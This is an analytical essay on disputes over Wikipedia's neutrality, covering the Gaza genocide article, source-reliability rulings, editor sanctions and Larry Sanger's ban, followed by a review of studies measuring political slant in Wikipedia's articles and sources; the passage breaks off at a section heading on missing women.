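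These editors had strong evidence to cite. In September 2025 a commission of inquiry concluded that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza. It found that Israel had carried out four of the five kinds of act listed in the 1948 Genocide Convention, and it treated statements by Israeli leaders as circumstantial evidence of intent. The commission was set up by the UN Human Rights Council but is independent and doesn't officially speak for the UN. In the same month the International Association of Genocide Scholars, which has about 500 members, passed a resolution reaching the same conclusion. Amnesty International agreed. Israel's foreign ministry called the commission's findings "fake" and accused the commissioners of serving as Hamas proxies.

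Editors renamed the article in July 2024, more than a year before the commission's report and the scholars' resolution. They were relying mainly on individual academics at the time, so a fair-minded editor could have thought the rename premature and still have supported the title by late 2025. The later findings don't show that the decision followed the rules, but they make it harder to argue that the editors invented a consensus.

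The comparison with the flat Earth is weaker. It refutes the idea that neutrality requires equal treatment, but hardly any expert doubts that the Earth is round, while some academics who study genocide or international law reject the charge against Israel. More than 40 advocacy groups, including CAIR, made a similar argument in their letter to the Wikimedia Foundation's board and Wikipedia's editors. According to NationofChange, they warned that Wales's approach could also legitimize Holocaust denial. That could happen if editors applied his approach without regard to the evidence, but the warning doesn't prove that the evidence on Gaza is equally one-sided, which is the point in dispute.

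In the letter, CAIR and the other signatories also argued that ideological bias and a potential financial interest made Wales unfit to comment on the article. More usefully, his opponents on the discussion page asked him to argue from sources. Some editors also referred him for discipline and wanted to ban him from editing on the subject, according to Pirate Wires, a media company that has published sharp criticism of Wikipedia's coverage of Israel.

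Wales's sentence has not replaced the original definition, which still opened the article in November 2026. By then, the article's list of those who recognize the genocide had grown to include state governments. According to the last paragraph of the introduction, Israel and its supporters deny the genocide, while genocide and legal scholars increasingly agree that it is one, although some academics and countries dispute this. The International Court of Justice, which is hearing South Africa's case against Israel, will probably not finish before 2029.

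### What the two opening sentences assert

Under the Genocide Convention, an act is genocide only if the perpetrator intends to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Lawyers also find intent the hardest element to prove. The article calls the destruction "intentional", which answers the main legal question without attributing that answer to anyone.

The list of supporting bodies further down the paragraph names many sources that readers can look up. It looks like in-text attribution, but the verb "recognised" presents the bodies' view as fact. Like "admitted", it implies that what follows is true, since nobody can recognize a genocide that isn't happening. "Concluded" would have presented the claim as the bodies' view and left the question open.

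Wikipedia can state a claim as fact if there is no serious dispute about it. The parties disagree about whose denial would make a dispute serious. Wales counted denials by governments, while Hemiauchenia gave these little weight because governments have interests to protect, and preferred investigators and scholars. Wikipedia's rules mostly favour Hemiauchenia's approach, because a government is a reliable source for its own position but not necessarily for anything else. But under the same rules, editors should treat conflicting assertions by reliable sources as opinions, so a few dissenting scholars could affect the outcome more than many dissenting governments.

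Wales's sentence has the opposite fault. It would be true if 95 bodies had called Israel's actions genocide and five had rejected the term, or the reverse. Because the sentence gives each group one verb, a reader would probably guess that the groups are about the same size. This creates false balance if experts strongly favour one answer.

The sentence also breaks a rule about attribution that Wales wanted editors to follow, because "multiple governments" is no more specific than "many people think." It omits scholars, the sources his opponents relied on most. "Rejected" also groups together people with very different views. Gizmodo contrasts Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, who denies that Israel has deliberately starved Gaza, with his predecessor Ehud Olmert, who believes that Israel has committed war crimes but does not call them genocide.

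An editor could improve on both sentences by writing that a UN-appointed commission of inquiry, the International Association of Genocide Scholars and Amnesty International have concluded that Israel is committing genocide in Gaza, that Israel denies it, and that the International Court of Justice has not ruled. Readers could easily check each of these statements, and they would learn something about the weight behind each position.

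I doubt this would have ended the argument, though the editor would at least have shown her choices. Supporters of the current wording could say that the attributed version presents a scholarly finding as somebody's opinion, like "Scientists believe that the Earth is round". Wales's supporters could ask why it names three accusers and only one denier. To defend her selection, she would need a source that surveys the experts.

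Wikipedia for a time had two articles about an Israeli operation in the Nuseirat refugee camp in June 2024, in which soldiers freed hostages and many Palestinians died. One described a rescue operation and relied on the official Israeli account, and the other described a massacre and relied on figures from the Gaza Health Ministry. In January 2025, after months of argument, editors merged them as "Nuseirat rescue and massacre". The new title uses a term from each side without attributing either. For more than six months, the choice of sources had determined whether a reader learned about a rescue or a massacre.

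### Decisions about single sources

Arguments about what is true often turn into arguments about sources. Researchers saw this in disputes on French Wikipedia about Sigmund Freud and the Shroud of Turin, a cloth that some Christians believe wrapped the body of Jesus. Editors first disputed one another's opinions, then argued about which works were scientific and whether their opponents had read them.

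On English Wikipedia, editors can settle such a question for many articles at once by rating a source. In June 2024 they declared the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) a generally unreliable source on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The ADL is an American Jewish organization that tracks and campaigns against antisemitism, and newspapers often cite its figures. An administrator who assessed the discussion found substantial evidence that the ADL acted as a pro-Israeli advocacy group and had published misinformation about the conflict without retracting it. The administrator also found that the ADL habitually confused criticism of Israel's government with antisemitism.

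Later that month, editors extended the rating to cases where antisemitism and the conflict overlap, such as when the ADL calls pro-Palestinian activists antisemitic. They still considered the ADL roughly reliable on antisemitism unrelated to Israel or Zionism.

The ADL called the decision part of a campaign to delegitimize the organization. Its chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, promised to do everything possible to persuade Wikipedia's leaders that they had misunderstood. Those leaders don't rate sources, however, so they could not easily help him. James Loeffler, a historian at Johns Hopkins University, thought comments by the ADL's leaders had heavily influenced the editors. In his view, the ADL went much further than most academic researchers in blurring the line between opposing Zionism and hating Jews.

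The administrator's three reasons differ in strength. Publishing false statements and leaving them uncorrected is a failure of accuracy, so it is a sound basis for calling a source unreliable. Advocacy is not a sound basis, because Wikipedia's policy says that a biased source can be reliable. The third reason falls between these two in strength, because whether a slogan against Zionism is antisemitic depends partly on how one defines antisemitism, and an editor who rules out the ADL's definition has taken a position in the dispute that the articles are supposed to describe.

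Attribution would have been another way to handle this. An article could report the number of antisemitic incidents the ADL counted, explain that the count included some anti-Zionist protests, and add that other researchers count differently. Once editors consider the source unreliable, however, they will usually leave the figure out, so readers can't judge it for themselves. Whether that is a loss depends on how serious the ADL's inaccuracies were compared with those of sources that editors still accept, which a list of the ADL's mistakes alone can't show.

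A request for comment on CBS News raised the question of whether editors should judge a source by its stated intentions. It began with Tony Dokoupil, a new evening anchor under editor-in-chief Bari Weiss, who told viewers that the press had often missed the story by putting too much weight on academics or elites and not enough on the average American. Masem, an administrator who had edited Wikipedia for twenty years, thought this might mean CBS would disregard experts. He wanted editors to watch the network but said they couldn't act until they saw how its reporting turned out. Another editor started a discussion in late June 2026, and it had reached no conclusion by August 6.

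That account comes from The Wikipedia Flood (2026), a blog that harshly accuses Wikipedia of bias against Israel. Its writer sees the debate as proof of a double standard and is sure that Al Jazeera would not face the same scrutiny, but he concedes that Masem was not an activist. Masem's caution was correct under the rules, because an anchor's promise to listen less to academics isn't a factual error. The promise conflicts with how Wikipedia assigns weight, since its editors generally rank scholarship above popular opinion. But if they downgraded CBS for that reason alone, they would be removing a source because it disagreed with them about whom to believe.

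Editors have also excluded a source for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. After news emerged in January 2025 that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, planned to expose the identities of editors whose contributions it considered antisemitic, editors put its website on Wikipedia's spam blacklist. This is understandable as self-defence, since links to the site might have helped to identify people, but it also made the foundation's publications harder to cite.

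### Sanctions against editors, and the reports about them

Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a panel of volunteers, can ban editors for misconduct but does not decide what articles should say. In early 2024 it banned three editors who had taken part in a pro-Israel campaign, one of whom had been telling others what to edit. Jewish Journal's *Gaming the Wiki System* (2025) describes how, in December 2024, the committee sanctioned three editors for their reported involvement in a Wikipedia channel on the chat platform Discord, run by the advocacy group Tech for Palestine. The offence was canvassing, which means alerting people to a discussion to influence its outcome.

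The following month the committee barred eight more editors from the topic, again for their conduct. It also created a penalty that limits an editor to making no more than a third of their edits on the conflict. The press described six of the barred editors as pro-Palestinian and two as pro-Israeli. This split is not evidence that pro-Palestinian editors misbehaved more, or that the committee was harder on them, unless we know how many editors were active on each side and how they behaved.

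In March 2025, the ADL published a report, *Editing for Hate*, in which it alleged that a group of editors had used deceptive and manipulative practices on articles about Jews and Israel. It said that some of them had earlier tried to coordinate anti-Israel edits, largely on Discord, that these efforts had intensified after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, and that Tech for Palestine had supported the campaign. Twenty-three members of the US House of Representatives cited the report in a letter to the Wikimedia Foundation. In August, House Republicans opened an investigation and sought the identities of anonymous editors.

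The historian Shira Klein objected that the ADL's report, which cites her research, misrepresented her findings and used a faulty method. She and Jan Grabowski had together found serious distortions in Wikipedia's coverage of the Holocaust in Poland, but he disagreed with her criticism, and they differed on whether the ADL had found such distortions on another subject.

In October 2026 the ADL returned to the subject with *Damage Done* (2026), which complains that bias still shapes Wikipedia and that nobody has reviewed even the work of editors who have since been banned. According to Israel National News' *ADL* (2026), the ADL's researchers identified 19 active accounts that shape how articles present Israel, Hamas and October 7. Edelson (2026), in a Hebrew report for Ynet, gives examples from the study, including editors removing evidence of sexual violence and changing an article's description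 of the murder of the Bibas family, Israeli hostages whom Hamas took to Gaza.

The complaint about unreviewed edits is valid. The committee punishes conduct and doesn't rule on content, so a banned editor's sentences stay until another volunteer decides to check them. Those sentences may still be accurate, since an editor who canvasses can cite her sources correctly. The right remedy would be to check each sentence against reliable sources, because restoring all the earlier text could bring back errors she had fixed.

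Tech for Palestine responded in November 2026 with its own report, *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia*, which traces the ADL's claims back to the edits and sources behind them and concludes that none holds up. According to the report, the ADL identified no false facts or antisemitic content that editors had added. The report puts Tech for Palestine's own activity at 260 edits in eight months, none of them in the core articles on the conflict. It also lists 17 pro-Israel efforts to manipulate Wikipedia since 2001, nine of which the group believes are still active, and calls on Wales to leave the Wikimedia Foundation's board.

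Both organizations have an interest in the outcome. The ADL is criticizing a community that had rated it unreliable, and Tech for Palestine is defending itself against an accusation. These interests don't make either organization wrong, but they are a reason to check both organizations' claims.

They also address different questions. Tech for Palestine asks whether editors added anything false. The ADL's examples mostly concern what editors removed or reworded, and an article can mislead through omissions even if every remaining sentence is true. But the ADL needs to show more than the removal of something unfavourable to Hamas, because editors are allowed to remove material that is poorly sourced or gets too much space. To settle any one example, a reader would need the sentence before and after the edit, the editor's stated reason, and a fair sample of what reliable sources said at the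 time.

The figure of 260 edits is weak evidence of how much influence the group had. An earlier press investigation gave the same number as a conservative estimate, so the real total could be higher. Edits also differ in importance, since 200 of them might only correct punctuation, while one comment in a close discussion could help decide the title of an article that millions of people read. But if the group never edited the core articles, it can't have been the main reason they read as they do.

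Some past efforts to influence Wikipedia are less open to doubt. In 2008, leaked emails appeared to show that CAMERA, a pro-Israel media watchdog, was recruiting editors to pose as people interested in other subjects until they became administrators, and then to use their powers on behalf of pro-Israel editors. Without the leak, the public record would have looked innocent. At least five editors were banned from editing for life.

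### Sanger's project and his ban

Sanger's complaint is broader than Gaza. In June 2026 he asked for approval to start a WikiProject (a group of editors who work together on a subject) called Intellectual Diversity. *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting 'anti-bias initiative'* (Bandler, 2026) reports that he wanted to make decisions more transparent, let editors use more sources, and restore what he regards as genuine neutrality. He has also proposed requiring certain high-ranking Wikipedians to disclose their real names.

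He told Bandler that he did not want Wikipedia to favour any side, only to stop being exclusively "GASP", his abbreviation for globalist, academic, secular and progressive. He cited the Gaza article as an example, because of its title and because he thought it buried Israel's perspective. He also cited the article on Yahweh, which he said describes an ancient Near Eastern god in Wikipedia's own voice, without the perspectives of the Jews and Christians who worship him. The Yahweh example supports his case well, because a historian of ancient religion and a rabbi may both be reliable about Yahweh, but on different questions, and editors have to choose which question the article is about when they write its opening sentence.

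While editors were discussing the project, Sanger posted a link to the discussion on X, where he had 91,000 followers. He wrote that there were lots opposed and "also lots in favor", according to 404 Media. Editors reported him for canvassing. They also cited an interview on an Indian podcast in which he urged people who saw an anti-Hindu bias on Wikipedia to join the site and his project and "learn how to play the game". Three days after he applied, a member of the Arbitration Committee closed the discussion and banned him indefinitely, on the stated grounds that participants generally agreed he had canvassed and was not there to build the encyclopedia. Many also worried that he was calling for editors' identities to be exposed.

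Sanger denied all the accusations. He said that he had not told his followers to take his side or even to comment, and that no rule barred him from mentioning the discussion on social media while it was going on. He called the process a kangaroo court, with no formal charges and no separation between prosecutors and judges.

In Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026), longtime editor Britta Gustafson defends the ban. She argues that the offence was inviting an outside audience, not proposing the project, because such an invitation brings in people from one side whose earlier edits nobody can examine. She also thinks Wikipedia's rules already produce balanced articles if editors put in the work. When somebody disputes a passage, the rule on due weight leads them to look for more and better sources.

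I find Gustafson more persuasive on the canvassing charge. Sanger worded his post neutrally, but he could predict which way most of his followers leaned. The committee had punished pro-Palestinian editors for the same offence eighteen months earlier, so editors had not invented the rule for him. Sanger's complaint about procedure is stronger. The discussion that led to an indefinite ban lasted a few days at most, and the people who judged him included many whose decisions he wanted to change.

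The rule against canvassing also makes his underlying complaint hard to test. If the editors active on a subject share an outlook, an outsider can't recruit others to balance them without breaking the rule, and an outsider who joins alone will lose most discussions. She may then give up, leaving the group as one-sided as before.

Researchers who analysed 5,414 editor profiles found rival camps on contentious subjects, with one camp's viewpoint tending to survive in the articles. Editors in that camp were more likely to revert others' changes, cite Wikipedia's policies, take part in arbitration and ban their opponents. Above all, they controlled which references an article cited. The researchers were surprised that editors could use policies meant to ensure balance to promote one point of view. Some of these editors may have prevailed because their sources were better, but counts of reverts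 and references don't show which editors did so and which merely outlasted everyone else.

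## Measurements of political slant in Wikipedia's text and sources

To find out whether Wikipedia as a whole leans left or right, researchers have scored thousands of articles by computer, mostly on US politics. Discussion pages can't show this because they record editors' arguments over single articles. The best-known measurements, from 2011 and 2012, found a mild lean towards the Democrats. The size of the lean depends on what researchers count, and the measurements provide little evidence of its cause.

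### How a slant index works

A slant index scores a text by how closely its vocabulary resembles that of one party's politicians. In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) built one for 433 American daily newspapers. They began with the 2005 Congressional Record, which prints what members of the US Congress say in debate. After discarding phrases that were too rare or too common in newspapers, they kept the 1,000 two- and three-word phrases that best distinguished Republicans from Democrats.

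One of the 1,000 phrases is "death tax", a name that conservative opponents coined for the federal tax on the property of people who have died. The tax's legal name is the estate tax. In 2005, Republicans in Congress used "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats used "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Among newspapers, the Washington Post used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", while the more conservative Washington Times used it only 1.3 times as often.

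Gentzkow and Shapiro turned such counts into a score by relating each phrase to the ideology of the members of Congress who used it, which they measured by George W. Bush's share of the 2004 presidential vote in the member's district or state. Suppose, with invented figures, that "death tax" makes up 1 in 1,000 of the listed phrases spoken by members from places where Bush won 40%, and 5 in 1,000 where he won 60%. A newspaper at 3 in 1,000 is halfway between, so on this phrase alone it resembles a member from a place where Bush won 50%.

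The full index combines all 1,000 phrases. For each phrase *p*, Gentzkow and Shapiro fitted a straight line that predicts the phrase's share of a member's listed phrases from the Bush vote. The line has intercept *a*ₚ and slope *b*ₚ. If *f*ₚ is the phrase's share in a newspaper, the newspaper's score is the sum of *b*ₚ(*f*ₚ − *a*ₚ) over all the phrases, divided by the sum of *b*ₚ². Phrases with steeper slopes get more weight, and a phrase whose use doesn't change with ideology has no effect on the score.

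The scores are noisy. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied the index to members of Congress, its correlation with the Bush vote was 0.61, so ideology accounted for about 37% of the variation. They suggest that the other 63% is probably noise, and that the share may be about the same for newspapers. They also left out one newspaper, the Chicago Defender, because its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the average. Many of its matches came from the phrase "African American", which liberal members use more often. The Defender is a Black newspaper, so the index counted its ordinary subject matter as political slant.

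Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that they can compare newspapers with one another but not with a standard of unbiased reporting. This matters because a writer who always uses the legal name "estate tax" instead of "death tax" will look like a Democrat. Even the Washington Times was closer to the Democrats in Congress than to the Republicans in its use of these two names.

Counting phrases is also a flawed way to measure slant in Wikipedia because it ignores attribution. "Opponents call it the death tax" adds as much to the Republican count as "the death tax" in Wikipedia's own voice. An article can score zero for slant by using both parties' phrases equally, but due weight doesn't require equal use if the reliable sources mostly agree with one party.

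### Ten years of articles on US politics

Greenstein and Zhu (2012), in *Collective Intelligence and Neutral Point of View*, applied the index to Wikipedia as it stood in January 2011. They shifted the scale so that a text with none of the 1,000 phrases scores zero, a Democratic lean is negative and a Republican lean is positive. They could score 28,382 of 70,668 articles on US politics. The other 60% contained none of the phrases, so they may have been neutral, or the index may just have been unable to measure them. Of the articles they scored, 11,524 contained exactly one listed phrase.

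The average score was −0.09, a lean towards the Democrats. Articles on civil rights averaged −0.16, those on trade leaned Republican at 0.06, and those on abortion and drugs were close to zero. The overall lean shrank from −0.53 in 2002 to −0.18 in 2003 and −0.07 in 2010. Greenstein and Zhu compare the 2010 figure to the scores of strongly Democratic-leaning newspapers such as the San Francisco Chronicle.

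The 2002 score of −0.53 is hard to take literally. The index is in units of vote share, and a text with none of the listed phrases corresponds to a place where Bush won 49% of the vote, so this score would put Wikipedia in a place where he won a negative share. This problem is rare with newspapers, because the average one used the listed phrases more than 13,000 times in 2005. A Wikipedia article with only one listed phrase gets its whole score from that phrase, which could appear in a quotation from a senator.

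In a shorter paper, *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012), Greenstein and Zhu attribute the decline mainly to new articles with the opposite slant, since most existing articles changed only mildly. Of 12,902 articles with a measurable slant in both their first and last versions, only 9% changed sides. Wikipedia as a whole could therefore move towards the middle while a given article kept its slant. The neutral point of view policy applies to each article, so a Republican-leaning article on trade doesn't make up for a Democratic-leaning one on civil rights.

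### Wikipedia and Britannica on the same subjects

Civil rights may be a subject that Democrats talk about more. To control for this, *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2018) pairs 3,918 Wikipedia articles with Encyclopædia Britannica articles on the same subjects, as both stood in June 2012. The average slant was −0.06 for Wikipedia and −0.02 for Britannica, where negative values lean Democratic. The gap was widest in the 28 pairs on corporations (−0.09 against 0.02) and nearly as wide in the 1,183 pairs on government (−0.14 against −0.05). On immigration, Wikipedia leaned slightly more Republican than Britannica. Greenstein and Zhu define "bias" as an article's distance from zero in either direction, which averaged 0.14 for Wikipedia and 0.07 for Britannica.

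Much of this difference comes from length. The average Wikipedia article had 4,113 words and the average Britannica article 1,778, so Wikipedia's articles had more chances to include a listed phrase; 73% of them did, compared with 34% of Britannica's. Every article without a listed phrase scores zero, which moves its encyclopedia's average towards neutral. Among articles that had a listed phrase, the two encyclopedias were about equally far from neutral. Dividing each average by the share of such articles gives a slant of about −0.08 for Wikipedia and −0.06 for Britannica, and a bias of about 0.19 for Wikipedia and 0.21 for Britannica.

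Greenstein and Zhu reach a similar conclusion with a different method. When they controlled for length, the gap in slant fell from 0.036 to 0.013, and per word Wikipedia was slightly closer to neutral than Britannica. The total number of loaded phrases matters more if people finish long articles, because they see every one, but the rate per word matters more if they read only a paragraph.

Greenstein and Zhu also checked whether the index was measuring word choice or only subject matter. A phrase like "Saddam Hussein" has no substitute that the other party prefers. A copy editor found that 638 of the 1,000 phrases did have substitutes, as "death tax" does, and the results held when Greenstein and Zhu used only those. This is reasonable evidence that the two encyclopedias differed in their wording, but it doesn't show which one's wording was better.

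Articles with more revisions were less biased, although the effect was small. Doubling the number of revisions was associated with a fall in bias of about 0.01, while doubling an article's length was associated with a rise of about 0.02. The 2012 working paper had seemed to find the reverse, because more revisions were associated with more bias, although more contributors were associated with less.

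These results are probably compatible. In 2012, Greenstein and Zhu held the number of contributors constant, so extra revisions meant the same people editing again, often because they were fighting. In 2018, they held revisions per contributor constant, so extra revisions meant extra people. So more editors seem to help, while more edits from the same editors do not. But most articles never get many editors. In the 2011 data, about 3% of articles received half of all revisions. Greenstein and Zhu also did not assign editors to articles at random, so the articles that attract many people may differ in other ways.

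All these figures are old, and the phrase list is older still. It includes "war in Iraq" and "personal accounts", a Republican term from the 2005 debate over Social Security. Researchers can rebuild the list from newer speeches. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026), for example, uses the 2021 Congressional Record to score Reddit comments. Wikipedia has changed too. The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson argues that new interpretations of its neutrality policy led it to take firmer positions on contested issues.

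### Mixed groups of editors

If more editors make an article less slanted, it may be because they disagree with one another. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2017 preprint, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2019), Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues tested whether politically mixed groups write better articles. Using a copy of English Wikipedia from December 2016, they scored each editor from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), based on how much text the editor had added to articles about American liberalism and American conservatism. They measured how mixed a group was by the variance of its members' scores. They judged article quality with a program that Wikimedia researchers had trained on editors' ratings, which run from "stub" to "featured article".

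Mixed groups of editors wrote better articles, even after Shi and colleagues controlled for length, number of edits, number of editors and the editors' experience. An increase of one unit in variance multiplied the odds of a higher quality class by about 18.6 for political articles and by about 2 for articles on social issues and science.

The effect is less dramatic than the 18.6 makes it sound. One unit of variance is the difference between a group whose members all have the same score and a group split evenly between the two extremes. Across all editors of political articles, the variance was only 0.04. If the 18.6 applies to variance in these units, a rise of 0.04 would increase the odds by about 12%.

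The political scores are also rough. Shi and colleagues asked 500 editors to complete a survey and 118 responded, but they could use only 28 responses to compare editors' scores with their party identification. The correlation was weak, at 0.35. An editor may spend years on articles about conservatism because she dislikes it. A well-organized and thoroughly referenced article can still favour one side, so high quality doesn't guarantee neutrality. Volunteers also choose where to edit, so those willing to work with opponents may be better editors to begin with. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that randomly assembled mixed groups might not do better.

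Their evidence from discussion pages helps explain how mixed groups might improve an article. The most mixed third of groups argued about a slightly narrower range of subjects than the least mixed third, but used a much more varied vocabulary. They also wrote more, had fewer hostile exchanges and cited Wikipedia's policies more often, especially those on neutrality and original research. This fits Britta Gustafson's view that disputes can lead editors to do better work, though the benefit depends on having people on both sides. Editors who answered the survey described lone dissenters taking on like-minded groups in conflicts that were more bitter and often ended in bans.

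### Facts about senators

The studies by Greenstein and Zhu and by Shi and colleagues were observational. Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow ran a field experiment, described in *Editorial bias in crowd-sourced political information* (2015). Kalla and Aronow added positive and negative facts, all with reliable sources, to the Wikipedia biographies of US senators and recorded which ones editors removed. Editors removed negative facts more often and faster than positive ones. The same test on recently retired and deceased senators found no such difference.

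The experiment doesn't show a lean towards either party, because sitting senators of both were protected. It does show that articles can favour their subjects even when every statement has a good source. The most likely explanation is that sitting senators have staff and supporters who watch their pages, though the experiment can't identify them. Wikipedia's stricter rules for biographies of living people might also make editors quick to delete criticism, but they cover retired senators too. The experiment's main weakness here is that it tested only senators' biographies, which get an unusual amount of attention. Editors may treat a new fact about a treaty or a tax quite differently.

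Kalla and Aronow chose the facts and supplied sources for all of them, so a shortage of reliable sources can't explain the result. It must come from what editors did with the facts. Few other measurements of Wikipedia rule out the sources as an explanation in this way.

### Declared leanings and sentiment

*The Wisdom of the Crowd Is Not a Forgone Conclusion* (Krebs, Oeberst and von der Beck, 2023) compared articles on controversial topics in Wikipedia and Britannica, which aim for neutrality, with articles in RationalWiki and the conservative Conservapedia, which openly take sides. The articles in RationalWiki and Conservapedia were more one-sided and used more moral language. Wikipedia's slant was not significantly larger than Britannica's.

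This suggests that a project's stated aim affects what its contributors write, or at least who contributes. Volunteers write all three wikis, so open editing alone doesn't make an encyclopedia neutral. But contributors chose which wiki to join, and people who want to fight for a cause will naturally join one that welcomes it, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of who joined. It is also an easy test for Wikipedia to pass, because an encyclopedia could be much more balanced than Conservapedia and still lean noticeably.

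David Rozado (2024), in a paper for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, measured how positive or negative the text was around the names of public figures, rather than counting party phrases. He found that Wikipedia's articles associated figures and organizations on the right with more negative sentiment than those on the left. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes the tendency found in research on public figures as "mild to moderate".

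Rozado's method covers text that contains no party slogans, but it has trouble distinguishing hostile writing from neutral reports of bad news, such as "The court convicted him of fraud." If more politicians on one side were convicted during the period, their articles ought to be more negative. The same measurement would point to bias if both sides had behaved equally badly, and sentiment scores alone can't distinguish the two cases.

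Johnson and colleagues make this criticism of sentiment analysis in general. They recommend the method only for closely matched texts, such as an article and the sources it cites. They also mention research showing that partisan American news outlets often express their lean by criticizing the other party rather than praising their own. Editors who cite more outlets that criticize Republicans could therefore make articles about Republicans more negative, even if they summarize every report faithfully.

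### Scoring the citations

Yang and Colavizza measured the political lean of Wikipedia's sources using 29 million citations from the English edition. Johnson and colleagues report that 85% of the citations had a web address, but that Yang and Colavizza could match only 16.6% (about 4.8 million) to a rating of political lean, and 10.4% (about 3 million) to ratings of both lean and reliability. These samples are large enough for statistical analysis, but they aren't representative, because rating services concentrate on news outlets while Wikipedia also cites books, journals and public records. Any lean found in the rated citations may therefore not hold for Wikipedia's citations as a whole.

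Even the citations with scores are hard to interpret. The ratings apply to whole outlets, although stories from the same outlet vary a lot. For example, editors consider HuffPost reliable except on politics, so a citation to it may support a sentence about a film. An editor may also cite a partisan magazine to attribute a partisan opinion to it, as the neutrality policy recommends. Counting citations doesn't distinguish this from relying on the magazine for a fact. The rating services also often measure bias, while Wikipedia's editors are supposed to assess reliability.

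### Sources, selection and wording

An article's slant can come from the available sources, from editors' choice among them, or from editors' wording. Most of the measurements above record only the combined slant from all three. Suppose we score texts about a town's high street closure from 0 for neutral to 10 for strongly opposed. In one town, all the published coverage averages 3, the sources that editors cite average 5, and the Wikipedia article scores 6. The available coverage accounts for 3 points, selection for 2 and wording for 1. In another town, the coverage and the cited sources both average 1, but the article scores 6, so editors added 5 points through wording.

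A researcher who scores only the finished articles will treat the two towns alike, even though the editors did very different things. In the first town's article, half of the lean came from the sources, and Wikipedia's due weight policy requires editors to follow reliable coverage even when it leans. In the second, editors turned nearly balanced sources into a complaint. Changing the wording would fix the second article but hardly affect the first.

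Johnson and colleagues urge researchers to separate the lean that comes from journalists' decisions about what to cover from the lean that Wikipedia's editors add when they choose sources. They work for or with the Wikimedia Foundation, which would look better if any lean came from the press. They also advise researchers to ask, "Will this communication make Wikipedia weaker or stronger?", which is an odd test for a finding about bias. Their distinction is still sound, and applying it could just as easily show that the lean comes from Wikipedia's editors.

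Researchers have no neutral body of knowledge to compare Wikipedia with. Britannica's experts have views of their own, and the language of US Congress members is a strange standard for an encyclopedia read worldwide. Most of the research also measures only tone, which a computer can score from the article alone. It doesn't measure whether articles give each view due weight or whether there are gaps in coverage across whole topics.

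A better design would score the same subject at several stages. For a sample of topics, researchers would collect everything published by a certain date, including publications that editors reject as unreliable. They would then apply the same measure to all of that coverage, the part that editors accept as reliable, the passages the article cites, and the article itself. The change from each stage to the next would show where the slant came in. Researchers who began with only the accepted sources could not distinguish an effect of the reliability rules from a feature of the available coverage.

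Researchers would have to apply the measure to passages rather than outlets, and record separately what an article says in its own voice and what it attributes to sources. If the lean shifted when editors judged which sources were reliable, researchers would also have to compare the error rates of accepted and rejected sources. To test how editors select facts, they could also run an experiment like Kalla and Aronow's, adding equally well-sourced facts that favour one party or the other and recording which ones stay in the articles.

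Some recent work compares Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia launched in October 2025 and written by a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* uses a language model to judge the political neutrality of 1,394 pairs of articles. The two earlier comparisons of the encyclopedias' ideology covered 6 and 395 pairs. Pairing articles controls for their subject but not for their sources. The paper notes earlier findings that Grokipedia uses unreliable sources more and differs most from Wikipedia on political and controversial subjects, so a gap between two articles could come from sources, selection or wording. Using a language model as the judge is also a problem, because these models are commonly trained on Wikipedia and may treat its style as the norm.

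*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) examines wording more directly by comparing how Wikipedia and Grokipedia describe the same event. It covers biographies of 1,162 politicians in February 2026 and 1,614 in November. In the opening example, Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signs a 2019 law banning abortion once a doctor can detect cardiac activity in the embryo. Wikipedia's sentence reports the signing plainly, while Grokipedia's begins with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". A program that classifies political text put the probability that the writer supports conservatives at 0.000005 for Wikipedia's sentence and 0.9999996 for Grokipedia's.

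The program's near-certainty is hard to justify from one sentence, since a liberal writer could also describe DeWine that way. "Pro-life" is the movement's name for itself, so using it is a choice of wording. But the phrase also tells readers about DeWine's record, which Wikipedia's sentence leaves out, so including it is also a choice of facts. To isolate the wording, researchers would have to compare sentences that contain the same facts.

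## Studies of what Wikipedia's sources leave out

A slant index can score only the articles that exist, so it can't measure omissions such as a scientist with no biography, or a flood that destroyed a town but has only one line in an article about the province. Johnson and colleagues point out that even if every article on a controversial subject were well balanced, the whole set could lean if editors had written articles about the notable negative events on only one side.

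### How a rule of proportion reproduces a gap

Due weight gives a view space roughly in proportion to the share of reliable sources on the topic that express it. A view that no reliable source expresses gets no space, however many people hold it. Under Wikipedia's notability rule, a topic with no reliable sources should have no article. A person is notable if several reliable, published, secondary sources, independent of her, have covered her substantially.

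An editor might want to write about a midwife who trained most of the other midwives in a rural district that never had a newspaper. He looks for coverage and finds a hospital staff list and an obituary by her son. The list is too brief to help establish notability, and the obituary isn't independent. He can't interview her former students and cite what they tell him, because that would be original research. If he writes the article anyway, another editor can nominate it for deletion, and after about a week of discussion an administrator will probably delete it. He could instead add a sentence about her to an article on the district's hospitals. A single sentence doesn't have to meet the notability standard, but it does have to meet the due weight standard, and the published histories discuss only the doctors.

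None of these editors has decided that midwives matter less than doctors. The historians may not have decided it either, if they worked from hospital records that doctors wrote. The editors also can't warn readers about the gap without a reliable source for the claim that the historians ignored the midwives.

When Donna Strickland shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Physics, she had no Wikipedia article, although her two co-winners had had theirs since 2005. *Survival of the Notable* (Huq and Ciampaglia, 2024) recounts that editors had drafted a biography of her but never published it because they did not consider her notable enough. Perhaps journalists had written too little about her, or editors had applied the notability rule more strictly to her than to the men. Research on Wikipedia's gender gap has to separate these two explanations.

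### Which women are missing

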